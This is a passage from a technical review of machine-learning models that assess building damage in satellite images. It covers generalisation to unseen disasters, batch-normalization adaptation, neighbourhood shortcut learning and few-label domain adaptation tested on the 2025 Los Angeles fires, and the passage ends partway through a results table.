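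This is good evidence that the official test can't rank networks whose scores are nearly equal. It is weak evidence for the general claim, because comparing two networks with almost the same in-distribution score doesn't show what happens when those scores differ widely. A network that fails on familiar disasters is unlikely to do well on new ones. In the comparison by Gerard and colleagues, the winner's network did better than the simplified one on both familiar and new disasters.

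It is also unclear why Dual-HRNet coped better. It was trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 60, with larger crops, lighter augmentation and a different loss function. Any of these might have mattered as much as the network's design. Benson and Ecker's other experiments are more informative on this point because they change only how a given network is trained and applied.

### Batch normalization and weight averaging

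Many CNNs, including ResNet50, have batch normalization layers, which put the outputs of each filter on a common scale. During training, the network processes images in small batches. For each filter, the layer calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the outputs across the batch, then replaces every output x with

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are weights that the network learns. The layer also keeps running averages of μ and σ². After training, it uses these averages for every new image.

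Suppose a filter responds to rubble. Over the training images, its outputs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Rubble gives 14, which the layer converts to (14 − 10) / 2 = 2, leaving γ and β aside. An ordinary roof gives 10, which becomes 0. Suppose a different camera then raises all of the filter's outputs by 10. The layer still uses the mean and standard deviation from training, so rubble becomes 7 and an ordinary roof becomes 5. Later layers learned to treat 2 as rubble, so the model may label ordinary roofs as damaged too.

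Adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN) recalculates μ and σ² on images of the new disaster. The mean is now 20, so rubble becomes 2 again and the roof becomes 0. The method needs no labels and doesn't change the learned weights. But it can't help if rubble in the new city triggers different filters. If the mean has risen because there is more rubble, recalculating it removes part of a real difference and may do harm.

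When training images come from several disasters, AdaBN can send later layers stronger signals than those they were trained on. Suppose half of each batch comes from a disaster where the filter's mean is 10 and half from one where it is 20, each with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the whole batch is 2² + 5² = 29, because it includes the distance between the two disasters. The standard deviation is therefore about 5.4, and rubble that is 4 above an ordinary roof is only 0.7 above it after rescaling. When AdaBN recalculates the mean and standard deviation on a single new disaster, the standard deviation is 2 and the same difference becomes 2, almost three times as large as in training.

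Benson and Ecker's solution, multi-domain AdaBN, fills each training batch with images from one disaster. The network then trains with a mean and variance computed from a single disaster's images, as it will when deployed.

They also tried stochastic weight averaging. They saved the ResNet50's weights after each of the last ten passes through the training data, and Dual-HRNet's after each of the last 40, then averaged each set into one network. The saved versions all have a low loss on the training images, and their average usually lies nearer the middle of the low-loss region. This is commonly thought to help because a small change in the data does less harm there than at the edge. The method needs no images from the new disaster, and the averaged network takes no longer to run.

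| Score on new disasters | ResNet50, harsh split | Dual-HRNet, harsh split | ResNet50, more training data | Dual-HRNet, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Weight averaging | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Multi-domain AdaBN | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The methods helped most where the network had done worst. With both methods, the ResNet50 trained on 11 disasters did almost as well as the unchanged version trained on 16 or 17. With more training data, most gains were only 0.01 or 0.02, less than the typical variation between the three groups of held-out disasters.

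The ResNet50's score on familiar disasters was 0.74 both before and after these changes, while its score on new ones rose by 0.15. This supports Benson and Ecker's claim better than the comparison between networks does, because the network design stayed the same. The generalization gap can mislead because it also shrinks when the score on familiar disasters falls. In their results, multi-domain AdaBN cut Dual-HRNet's gap on the harsh split from 0.14 to 0.04, but about 0.04 of that reduction came from a lower score on familiar disasters.

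### A more favourable verdict from the Red Cross

Valentijn and colleagues, working with the Netherlands Red Cross, were more optimistic in the same year. They tested Caladrius, the model Verschoor also used, on 175,289 buildings from 13 xBD disasters, excluding earthquakes and wildfires. Caladrius works from known building outlines.

They report that performance does not correlate with the type of hazard, the region or the satellite's viewing angle. For each of the 13 disasters, they trained a separate model on 80% of that disaster's buildings and tested it on another 10%. The result therefore shows which disasters are hard for a model with local training data, but not how a model performs when the region or viewing angle changes between training and use.

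The evidence is limited even for that narrower question. The team compared AUC scores for telling destroyed buildings from all others, and these ranged only from 0.87 to 1.00. The 1.00, for the Guatemala eruption, is based on about three destroyed buildings. Lighting had the clearest relationship with performance, and scores were lower for some positions of the sun.

Only two disasters, the Joplin tornado and the Nepal floods, served as unseen test events. The team scored performance on them by macro F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the four damage levels.

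| Training data for the Joplin test | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Moore tornado | 0.627 |
| Moore and Tuscaloosa tornadoes | 0.683 |
| Both tornadoes and Hurricane Michael | 0.715 |
| Both tornadoes and Hurricanes Michael and Matthew | 0.733 |
| Seven mixed disasters, no tornadoes | 0.485 |
| Joplin itself | 0.787 |

The best model trained without Joplin images reached 93% of the score of the model trained on Joplin. Adding images of Hurricane Harvey, which mainly caused flooding, to the training data lowered macro F1 slightly to 0.717. A model trained on seven mixed disasters, none of them tornadoes, still found 81% of the destroyed buildings but only 8% of those with minor damage.

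In Nepal, the best model without local training reached a macro F1 of 0.258, 53% of the 0.482 reached with local training. It had trained on floods in the US Midwest, and it found none of the buildings that had minor damage or were destroyed. Its AUC was 0.395, which is worse than guessing, although the test contained only about 19 destroyed buildings. Adding more floods to the training data didn't help. The researchers suspect that the damage in Nepal looked different from that in the other disasters, but they found no firm explanation.

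The results are closer to Benson and Ecker's than the papers' conclusions suggest. On new disasters, Dual-HRNet kept 92% of its familiar-disaster score with more training data, while the ResNet50 on the harsh split kept 59%. These shares nearly match the 93% for Joplin and 53% for Nepal, though the underlying scores differ. Valentijn and colleagues put more weight on Joplin, which they call the first evidence that such a model can work well enough in an emergency without local labels. But they also advise checking part of the output by hand, since nobody knows in advance whether a model will do as well on the next disaster as it did on Joplin or as poorly as it did on Nepal.

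The choice of training disasters explains much of the good result. The model tested on Joplin was trained on two other tornadoes, while the training set in Benson and Ecker's harsh split had none. Without those two tornadoes, the Red Cross model's score fell to 62% of the score with local training. Macro F1 also penalizes failure on one damage level less than the xView2 score does, because the xView2 score uses a harmonic mean. For the model trained and tested on Nepal, macro F1 was 0.48 but the harmonic mean was 0.07. In five of the 13 disasters the harmonic mean was zero, even with local training. Supplying the building outlines probably mattered less, because networks that had to find the buildings did so almost as well in new disasters as in those they were trained on.

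### Gains reported in 2026

Gençoğlu and Ekenel (2026), in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains*, report gains of up to 27% on unseen disasters. They started from MambaBDA, a recent network that is not a CNN. It reads the image as a long sequence, which makes it easier to relate distant parts. They tried three additions:

- a focal loss, which gives more weight to pixels that the network finds hard to classify
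- attention gates, which weaken activations in parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task
- an alignment module, which shifts the activation maps from the earlier image to match the later one

The network was trained on xBD and tested on Hurricane Ida in 2021, the 2022 floods in Pakistan and the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey.

| Version (overall xView2 score) | xBD | Pakistan | Ida | Turkey |
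|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified MambaBDA | 0.781 | 0.296 | 0.407 | 0.252 |
| Focal loss and attention gates | 0.788 | 0.566 | 0.393 | 0.271 |
| Alignment and attention gates | 0.791 | 0.479 | 0.465 | 0.265 |
| All three | 0.792 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.252 |

The 27% is a rise of 27 percentage points in Pakistan, from 0.296 to 0.566, so the score nearly doubled. Most of the rise comes from minor damage, where F1 rose from 0.05 to 0.54. F1 for major damage rose by only 0.03, and F1 for destroyed buildings fell slightly. The model did improve in Pakistan, but the formula makes the improvement look larger, because the harmonic mean of the four F1 scores rose by 0.36 while their ordinary mean rose by 0.14.

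The version that did best in Pakistan did slightly worse than the unmodified network on Hurricane Ida. In Turkey, almost all of the 0.25 score came from finding buildings. The unmodified network's damage score there was 0.0002, and the best modified version reached only 0.02.

Gençoğlu and Ekenel tested nine modified versions, and the 27% comes from the one that did best in Pakistan. An agency couldn't choose a version that way on the first day of a disaster, because it would have no Pakistani labels. If it chose the version with the best xBD score, which has all three additions, it would gain 0.08 in Pakistan, 0.02 on Hurricane Ida and nothing in Turkey. All ten versions, including the unmodified one, scored within 0.014 of each other on xBD, but their Pakistan scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. Six years on, this is stronger evidence that small differences on the official test are a poor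 guide to performance on new disasters.

In the preprint *Geographic Bias Analysis and Cross-Domain Generalization in Deep Learning-Based Building Damage Assessment*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Kshirsagar, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ask whether the competition's top three models perform better in certain regions. They argue that geography matters more than the amount of training data. Their main example is Nepal, which they say has the most training images and the worst performance.

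Their own results don't support this. The winning model's F1 for major damage in Nepal was 0.87, one of the highest of the 17 locations. For the Sunda Strait tsunami, it scored zero on all three levels of damage. Almost all buildings there were intact, so a shortage of damaged examples could explain the zeros just as well as geography. The paper also attributes Nepal's result partly to damage from the 2015 earthquake, but xBD's Nepal images show the 2017 floods. The team tested on 10% of the images from each location, and the training data included the same disasters, so these are in-distribution scores.

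The preprint also reports a more useful experiment, in which the team retrained the winning model three times, each time leaving out one location: Texas (Hurricane Harvey), Haiti (Hurricane Matthew) or Portugal (the 2017 wildfires). They then adapted each retrained model with 30 labelled samples from the omitted location and three extra image channels that emphasise edges, contrast and fine detail.

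| F1 | Location in training data | Location left out | Left out, then adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, minor damage | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Texas, major damage | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Haiti, minor damage | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Haiti, major damage | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Portugal, minor damage | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Portugal, major damage | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

F1 for intact buildings also fell sharply, from about 0.9 to between 0.62 and 0.67, unlike in the tests by Gerard and colleagues. Scores for Texas fell considerably even though the training data still included other US floods and hurricanes.

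Kshirsagar and colleagues report that F1 improved by an average of 40.8% for minor damage and 60.0% for major damage, relative to the model trained without data from the location. The average absolute gain was 0.13 for both levels, and the percentage is higher for major damage only because its F1 started lower. The gains still matter, since a relief agency can feasibly label 30 samples. In Haiti and Portugal, those samples brought F1 for minor and major damage close to, or slightly above, the scores with the location in the training data.

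The team also tried CORAL, which needs no labels. It adjusts the network until its internal features vary together in the same way in source and target images. Combined with the extra channels, it improved F1 for major damage by an average of 39.5%. F1 rose by 62% in Haiti and 75% in Portugal but fell by 19% in Texas, a case of negative transfer. Without labels from Texas, an analyst would have had no direct way to notice the loss.

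Some newer benchmarks are designed to test models on unseen disasters. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recommends splits in which each combination of region and disaster appears in only one subset. According to *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026), the organisers of the 2026 competition based on BRIGHT, the radar collection described above, used hidden labels from two disasters absent from the training data for the final ranking. These were a 2025 wildfire in California and a 2025 hurricane in Jamaica. The fire destroyed 65% of the buildings in the test area, while the hurricane left 55% damaged but standing, so a model can't do well on both by assuming one typical mix of damage.

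## Whether damage models look at the building or at its neighbourhood

Disasters tend to damage whole streets, so a model can grade most buildings correctly from the state of the houses next door. This method fails for a single collapsed house in an intact street, and some disasters leave many such houses.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

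Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned position instead of shape, so it sorted new pictures with this layout correctly but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

Classifiers often use the background of a photograph as a shortcut. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on pictures from wildlife cameras. It misidentified 19% of animals at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. With pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates were 8% and 20%, still more than double at new locations, so the background was only part of the problem.

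Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used Waterbirds, a standard test made by pasting birds onto pictures of water or land, in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. A ResNet-50 classified 94% of the birds correctly overall, but only 75% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When its training data had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, accuracy in the worst combination was 33%.

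### How strongly damage clusters

For buildings, the background includes other buildings, and their damage is a useful clue. Hasan and Yeum (2026), in *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer*, measured how strongly damage clusters in xBD with a statistic called Moran's I:

I = (n / Σ wᵢⱼ) · (Σ wᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ / Σ zᵢ²)

Here n is the number of buildings, and zᵢ is the damage level of building i, from 0 to 3, minus the mean level. The weight wᵢⱼ can be 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. Two neighbours that are both above or both below the mean raise I. Four houses in a row with levels 3, 3, 0 and 0 give an I of 0.33, while 3, 0, 3 and 0 give −1. In a large town, a random pattern of damage gives a value close to 0.

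The average was positive for every type of disaster, from 0.17 for the one earthquake to 0.59 for volcanic eruptions in the training images. Floods averaged slightly more than wildfires in the training images (0.36 against 0.33) but much less in the test images (0.20 against 0.57). Hasan and Yeum write that damage clusters more strongly in hurricanes and wildfires than in floods, but this is true only of the test images. The type of disaster is therefore a rough guide to how well a building's damage can be predicted from that of its neighbours.

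Some of the clustering may come from the labels. *xFBD* (Melamed, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows a group of buildings that are labelled as having minor damage but look no different from the intact ones beside them. A model can't reproduce such labels from the roofs alone.

### Nine models and the buildings that differ from their neighbours

Guo, Wan and colleagues tested nine damage models for this shortcut in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*. They used the 53,850 buildings in xBD's official test set, so all the disasters were familiar to the models. They counted as neighbours all buildings within 64 pixels, or about 30 metres, and defined four main groups:

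- concordant: at least 75% of the neighbours have the same damage level (43,056 buildings)
- isolated damaged: the building is damaged, but fewer than 25% of its neighbours are (704)
- isolated intact: the building is intact, but at least 75% of its neighbours are damaged (544)
- level-discordant: the building and at least 25% of its neighbours are damaged, but fewer than 25% share its level (694)

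The last three groups make up 3.6% of the test set, so a model could misclassify every building in them and lose only 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

A low score on isolated damage doesn't prove that a model relies on the neighbourhood, because such damage may be harder to see. So the team also cut 500 damaged buildings out of damaged surroundings and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, onto vacant ground among intact buildings in other images. They also moved 500 intact buildings from intact surroundings to sites among badly damaged buildings. They pasted each building into both the earlier and the later image. The results for moved buildings exclude floods.

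| Model | Macro-F1, all buildings | Isolated damaged: found | Isolated intact: labelled intact | Damaged, moved among intact: labelled damaged | Intact, moved among damaged: labelled damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeOS (ResNet-101) | 0.81 | 50% | 75% | 16% | 82% |
| ChangeOS (Swin-T) | 0.81 | 57% | 75% | 17% | 76% |
| xView2 winner | 0.82 | 60% | 72% | 20% | 87% |
| ChangeStar | 0.80 | 65% | 57% | 11% | 86% |
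| Strong Baseline | 0.80 | 68% | 61% | 21% | 78% |
| DisasterAdaptiveNet | 0.80 | 65% | 62% | 23% | 73% |
| MambaBDA | 0.81 | 61% | 71% | 16% | 78% |
| Damage-TriageFormer | 0.79 | 63% | 71% | – | – |
| KR-GAT | 0.79 | 56% | 78% | – | – |

All nine models graded at least 94% of concordant buildings correctly, but missed a third to half of the isolated damaged buildings. Models that found more isolated damage also tended to mark more isolated intact buildings as damaged. The xView2 winner had the highest macro-F1 but ranked fifth on the average of these two measures.

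The results for moved buildings are strong evidence that the models use a building's surroundings as a shortcut. Pasting could also confuse a model in other ways, such as through differences in light between the two images, but general confusion would not make damaged buildings look intact in intact areas and intact buildings look damaged in damaged areas. When the team erased buildings and left their damaged surroundings, the models still assigned damage to 56% to 89% of the empty sites.

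Damage-TriageFormer and KR-GAT receive the building's outline as an input. Guo and colleagues conclude that these models' decisions also follow the neighbourhood when a building is moved, but they give no figures for this test. The only evidence for these two models is that they did little better than the others on real isolated buildings.

### Why isolated damage is hard to find

The team trained a classifier on tight crops, which show only the building and a 4-pixel rim, to see how well a model could do without the neighbourhood. It labelled 90% to 91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, and 4% to 5% of the moved intact ones. The building's own pixels were therefore enough to judge most of these cases.

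Real isolated damage was much harder to detect. The tight-crop classifier found 57% of it, compared with 58% for the same kind of network with a wider crop. The tight crop did reduce false alarms, raising the share of isolated intact buildings labelled intact from 75% to 84%. The shortcut therefore explains the false alarms better than it explains the missed damage.

Guo and colleagues suggest that isolated damage is too rare in training, with 4,742 examples, and may look different from the spread-out debris of a levelled street. Labelling errors could also be a cause. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of 30,000 intact buildings in intact streets as damaged, they would add 300 false cases to a group of only 704. A model that correctly called those buildings intact would be scored as missing damage.

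Floods are an exception because xBD's scale grades flood damage partly by the water around a building, so a model has to use pixels outside the building. Switching to the tight crop lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 for floods but by only 0.01 for other disasters. The scale also counts nearby lava as damage, so the same reasoning should apply to eruptions, although the team treats only floods separately.

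### Adding two experts to an existing model

The team left the existing model unchanged and added two small networks, which they call experts. One is the tight-crop classifier. The other sees a wider area, but in half of its training examples the team replaced the building's surroundings with those of another building from the same disaster, and half of these replacements came from damaged buildings. The label stayed the same, so the surroundings became a less reliable clue. The team also showed this network isolated and level-discordant buildings five times as often.

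Roder and Schweighofer use a similar method for photographs. On the Waterbirds dataset, putting birds on new backgrounds raised accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background from 33% to 92%, even though the original training photographs had no birds on the "wrong" background.

For each building, the plug-in multiplies the probabilities from the three networks and chooses the damage level with the largest product. Suppose there are only two levels, "damaged" and "intact", and the existing model gives "damaged" a probability of 0.30, the swap-trained expert 0.45 and the tight-crop expert 0.95. The product is 0.128 for "damaged" and 0.70 × 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.019 for "intact", so the building is labelled damaged. A majority vote would have chosen "intact". Multiplication lets one confident network outweigh two unsure ones, which helps only if its confidence is justified.

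The plug-in cut the share of moved intact buildings that the seven models labelled as damaged from 73–87% to 27–44%, and raised the share of moved damaged buildings they recognised from 11–23% to 42–54%. Gains on real buildings were smaller. Averaged over isolated damaged and isolated intact buildings, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.6 percentage points, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. Detection of isolated damage improved for five models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, and all nine still missed more than a third of it.

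Macro-F1 rose by 0.003 to 0.021, but the experts' design probably had little to do with this, because combining a wide-crop classifier with two more ordinary classifiers raised macro-F1 by about as much. However, only the special experts improved accuracy on isolated buildings.

The plug-in needs an outline of every building. It also needs the type of disaster, because the team switches it off for floods. When left on for floods, it lowered macro-F1 for five of the nine models. On BRIGHT's radar images, it reduced false alarms but found only 7% to 11% of isolated damaged buildings. The tight-crop expert alone found 12%, so radar may miss much of this damage.

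### İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes

In xBD's non-flood disasters, 10% of damaged buildings stand in mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the February 2023 earthquakes, 43% (75 of 176) did. A hypothetical model that finds 95% of damaged buildings in damaged surroundings and 55% of those in mostly intact surroundings would have a recall of 0.91 at xBD's share and 0.78 at İslahiye's, even if the damaged buildings themselves looked the same. The difference in surroundings changes P(x | damaged) in the mixture formula, because the image x includes part of the street.

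Guo and colleagues ran three of the models on 2,496 buildings in İslahiye, of which 2,320 were intact, 104 damaged and 72 destroyed. Neither the models nor the experts had trained on this event.

| Model | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 with plug-in | Destroyed buildings found alone | Destroyed buildings found with plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeOS (ResNet-101) | 0.35 | 0.49 | 1% | 32% |
| MambaBDA | 0.48 | 0.52 | 32% | 41% |
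| xView2 winner | 0.47 | 0.52 | 31% | 42% |

ChangeOS alone was barely useful, since labelling every building intact would give a macro-F1 of 0.32. The plug-in helped all three models, but they still missed more than half of the destroyed buildings. On the snowy outskirts, MambaBDA wrongly labelled 11 of 38 intact buildings as damaged, and the plug-in reduced this to two. The team attributes these false alarms to snow brightening the ground around the houses.

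The test doesn't show how much of the poor performance came from isolated damage. The before and after images came from different satellites and were misaligned by up to 5 metres before the team corrected them. The labels also follow BRIGHT's scale instead of xBD's. The team didn't compare the plug-in with three ordinary networks here, so some of its gain may come simply from combining models.

### Training on pasted buildings

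Melamed and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2022 and tried to solve it with new training images. Their xFBD dataset contains 8,027 image pairs made from 131 scenes of the Palu tsunami. They made each "after" image by blending one damaged building into a picture taken before the disaster. The "before" image came from another date, so that the building was not the only change. The top five xView2 models almost always missed the damage, and the best F1 for destroyed buildings was 0.11.

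The team then fine-tuned the fourth-placed model on xFBD and tested it on 45 real isolated damaged buildings and 45 intact ones. F1 rose from 0 to 0.51 for major damage and from 0 to 0.19 for destroyed buildings, but fell from 0.70 to 0.66 for intact buildings.

Guo and colleagues got a less favourable result when they retrained a wide-crop classifier with such composites. It found 88% of the pasted buildings in xFBD but improved little on real xBD buildings. There, detection of isolated damage rose from 58% to 61%, but the share of isolated intact buildings labelled intact fell from 75% to 73%, and macro-F1 fell from 0.785 to 0.773. The classifier had probably learned to use the look of the composites as a new shortcut.

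The two results are compatible. Melamed and colleagues took their 45 damaged buildings from the Palu scenes they also used for xFBD's test images, while Guo and colleagues tested on all the disasters in xBD's test set. The two studies also used different networks. Retraining on pasted buildings can therefore help with real buildings in the same disaster, but there is little evidence that it helps in other disasters.

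### Models that use the neighbours deliberately

Other researchers give the model more information about neighbouring buildings in the hope of better transfer. Ismail and Awad (2022), in *Towards Cross-Disaster Building Damage Assessment with Graph Convolutional Networks*, linked nearby buildings in a graph and let the network combine their features. They trained it on a flood, a tornado and an eruption, then tested it on a Californian wildfire. It had higher accuracy than a similar CNN (0.85 versus 0.61) but a lower macro-F1 (0.31 versus 0.39). A model that labelled every building intact would get the same scores as the graph network, so the higher accuracy is not evidence of better transfer.

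Hasan and Yeum's graph network links each building to its 16 nearest neighbours and adds a weighted sum of their features to its own. The weights depend on the buildings' features and on a function of distance that combines three terms of the form exp(−d/ρ), where d is the distance between two buildings and ρ sets how quickly influence fades. For a house 100 metres away, the term is 0.007 when ρ is 20 metres and 0.37 when ρ is 100 metres. The network learns different values of ρ for each type of disaster. The loss also penalises errors that cluster in space.

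The network was tested on disasters included in its training data, on each xBD disaster in turn with that disaster left out of training, and on Ida-BD, a separate dataset of Hurricane Ida.

| Macro-F1 | Familiar disasters | Held-out disasters | Ida-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each building alone | 0.822 | 0.433 | 0.275 |
| Plain graph network | 0.841 | 0.453 | 0.295 |
| Full graph network | 0.873 | 0.503 | 0.335 |

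Using neighbours improved the scores in all three tests, but the generalization gap shrank only from 0.39 to 0.37. The full network also receives the new disaster's type as an input, which an agency would normally know. This input accounts for little of the gain, since a version without it still reached 0.490 on held-out disasters. When the team held out the Mexico City earthquake, the network had no other earthquake from which to learn a suitable ρ, but macro-F1 still rose from 0.470 to 0.548.

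These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues. Hasan and Yeum averaged over all buildings, most of which resemble their neighbours, while the moved buildings show how models perform when a building differs from its neighbours. Hasan and Yeum's network, listed as KR-GAT in the earlier table, missed 44% of isolated damaged buildings but raised the fewest false alarms among isolated intact ones, so deliberately using neighbours did not make it clearly worse than the other models.

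Hasan and Yeum warn that neighbouring buildings can mislead a model where damage is only weakly clustered. Their held-out disasters come from xBD, where isolated damage is rare, so the gain from using neighbours may not carry over to a town like İslahiye. Guo and colleagues did not run KR-GAT on İslahiye.

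## The 2025 Los Angeles fires and adaptation with few labels

In January 2025, wildfires destroyed more than 16,000 structures in Los Angeles County, most of them in the Eaton fire around Altadena and the Palisades fire on the coast. Wang and colleagues used both fires to test a ResNet-50 classifier trained only on older disasters. Its input was one crop of each building from an image taken after the fire. The classifier had an accuracy of 85.72% and an F1 of 0.0047 in the Eaton area, and an accuracy of 34.98% and an F1 of 0.0009 in the Palisades area.

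A model that called every building intact would get almost exactly these accuracies. In the Eaton area, 3,752 of the 26,280 buildings are damaged, so it would be right for the other 22,528, or 85.72%. In the Palisades area, 5,073 of the 7,799 buildings are damaged, so it would be right for only 34.95%. The F1 scores correspond to finding about nine damaged buildings in the Eaton area and two in the Palisades area, averaged over three training runs. The classifier failed equally badly in both areas, but someone who saw only the Eaton accuracy would not have noticed.

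The cause is harder to identify. The training data came from 14 xBD disasters, including the Woolsey fire near Los Angeles. About 15% of all xBD buildings have major damage or worse, close to the 14% in the Eaton area, and recall doesn't depend on this share. The satellites that photographed the two fires, WorldView-2 and WorldView-3, also supplied images for xBD. Appearance shift is the remaining explanation, but a comparison with another model below suggests that this classifier was also unusually fragile.

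### Ways to adapt a model without labels

Domain adaptation adjusts a trained model using images from the new event. Most methods work on the model's features, the list of numbers that the last filter layer passes to the final classifier. In training, the classifier learns a boundary between the features of damaged and intact buildings. In a new event, a building's features can fall on the wrong side of that boundary.

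One family of methods pulls the two sets of features together. In each training step, the network processes a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images, and the engineer minimises

loss = classification loss on source images + λ · distance between source and target features

The distance may compare the features' averages or how the features vary together, which is what the CORAL method that Kshirsagar and colleagues tried on xBD compares. The number λ sets how much weight matching the features gets relative to predicting the source labels correctly.

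Adversarial training replaces the fixed distance with a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish source features from target features. The feature extractor is trained to make the discriminator fail. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the features contain nothing it can use to identify the event. *Rapid disaster damage assessment using deep adversarial sliced Wasserstein domain adaptation* (AlNaimi, Al-Homaid and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with a distance that projects both sets of features onto many lines and measures how far the points would have to move along each line to coincide.

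In self-training, the model labels the target images itself. The engineer keeps the high-confidence labels, called pseudo-labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process. This works if most of the early labels are right. In the Palisades area, the starting model missed nearly all of the damaged buildings, so simple self-training would mostly reinforce its tendency to label buildings as intact.

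Source-free adaptation works without the old images. Wang and colleagues consider this useful because licences can restrict the sharing of detailed satellite images, and because moving and processing a large archive takes time. Many source-free methods freeze the final classifier and change only the feature extractor, so that the new buildings' features fall on the correct side of the old boundary. They often use pseudo-labels to decide which side is correct. AdaBN, which Benson and Ecker used on xBD, is a simpler source-free method that only recalculates means and variances.

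### Why matching fails when damage shares differ

Suppose an engineer adapts a model from the Eaton area, where 14% of buildings are damaged, to the Palisades area, where 65% are. If the adaptation perfectly matches the distribution of features between the two areas, the classifier flags the same share of buildings, q, in both.

Where a share π of buildings is damaged, a model that flags a share q must mislabel at least |q − π| of all buildings. If q is too small, it misses some damaged buildings, and if q is too large, it flags some intact ones. Adding the two error rates gives

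error in Eaton + error in Palisades ≥ |q − 0.14| + |q − 0.65| ≥ 0.51

A model that makes no mistakes in the Eaton area flags 14% of buildings in both areas, and therefore mislabels at least 51% of buildings in the Palisades area. If it flags 40% in both, the minimum error is 26% in the Eaton area and 25% in the Palisades area. The two minimum errors add up to at least 51 percentage points for any flagged share q. Better matching can't lower this bound, because the bound already assumes a perfect match.

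If both towns had the same share of damaged buildings, this bound would disappear, but adaptation could still fail. The two sets of features could match overall even if intact grey roofs in the new town had the same features as heaps of ash in the old one.

If the engineer knew the new damage share, weighting the source images would solve the first problem. Each damaged Eaton building would count about 4.6 times and each intact one about 0.4 times, which would raise the damaged share from 14% to 65%. But the new share is unknown just after a fire, and estimating it from the number of flagged buildings fails when appearance has shifted too, as shown in the first section.

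Wang and colleagues derive a related limit from information theory. They imagine pairs of source and target buildings whose labels agree as often as the two damage shares allow, and whose images have nothing else in common. If the features keep only what the source image can explain about the target image, some uncertainty about the target label remains. Fano's inequality converts that uncertainty into a minimum error rate, which is about 27% for damage shares of 14% and 65%. Because the pairing is artificial, this figure doesn't predict the error of any real method. It supports the more modest claim that a model may need information about damage in the new event as well as knowledge from old ones.

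### How PANDA uses 50 damaged buildings

PANDA, short for Positive-Anchored Domain Adaptation, is the method that Wang and colleagues propose. It gets this information from a few buildings that an analyst has marked as damaged. Training a classifier from examples of one class and many unlabelled examples is known as positive-unlabelled learning. *Building Damage Mapping with Self-Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2021) had already applied it to the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, the Palu tsunami and Hurricane Michael. PANDA adds a model pretrained on past disasters, and works as follows:

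1. Engineers train a feature extractor and a classifier on past disasters. They then freeze the classifier and no longer need the old images.
2. An analyst marks 50 damaged buildings in the new event. The program also takes 2,000 unlabelled buildings from the same area.
3. The program keeps a typical feature vector for each class, called a prototype, and updates it as training proceeds. Each unlabelled building gets a vote for the class with the nearest prototype.
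4. The program combines each new vote with the building's earlier ones, at weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A building starts at 0.5, so one vote for "damaged" moves it only to 0.55, while ten in a row move it to 0.83.
5. A second classifier, the Verifier, learns from the 50 labels and the combined votes. When it is confident that a building is intact, "intact" replaces the combined vote for that training step.
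6. The Verifier's confident labels, together with the analyst's 50, train the feature extractor through the frozen classifier. This step skips buildings about which the Verifier is unsure.

The method needs the confident "intact" labels in step 5 because the analyst supplies only damaged examples, and a model that classified every building as damaged would fit them perfectly. When Wang and colleagues relied on the combined votes alone, F1 on a volcanic eruption from xBD fell from 0.83 to 0.47.

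PANDA also pulls together the features of buildings that the frozen classifier puts in the same class. Some of these pairs are wrong, such as an ash heap and a grey roof, so PANDA reduces their influence. A common loss for a pair is 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, from −1 to 1. PANDA uses 2√(1 − c) instead. With the common loss, a dissimilar pair with c = −0.5 pulls on the features about twice as hard as a similar pair with c = 0.9. With PANDA's loss, it pulls about half as hard. This component mattered less than the Verifier and its corrections. Removing it lowered F1 from 0.83 to 0.74 on the eruption but only from 0.92 to 0.91 on a tornado.

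### Results in Los Angeles

Wang and colleagues compared PANDA with several other methods that use the same images. DCPL, a source-free method, trains on pseudo-labels and needs no labels from an analyst.

| Method | Labelled buildings per fire | F1, Eaton | F1, Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | None | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Source model, treating unlabelled buildings as intact | 50 damaged | 0.15 | 0.03 |
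| DCPL | None | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 25 damaged, 25 intact | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 50 damaged, 50 intact | 0.84 | 0.81 |
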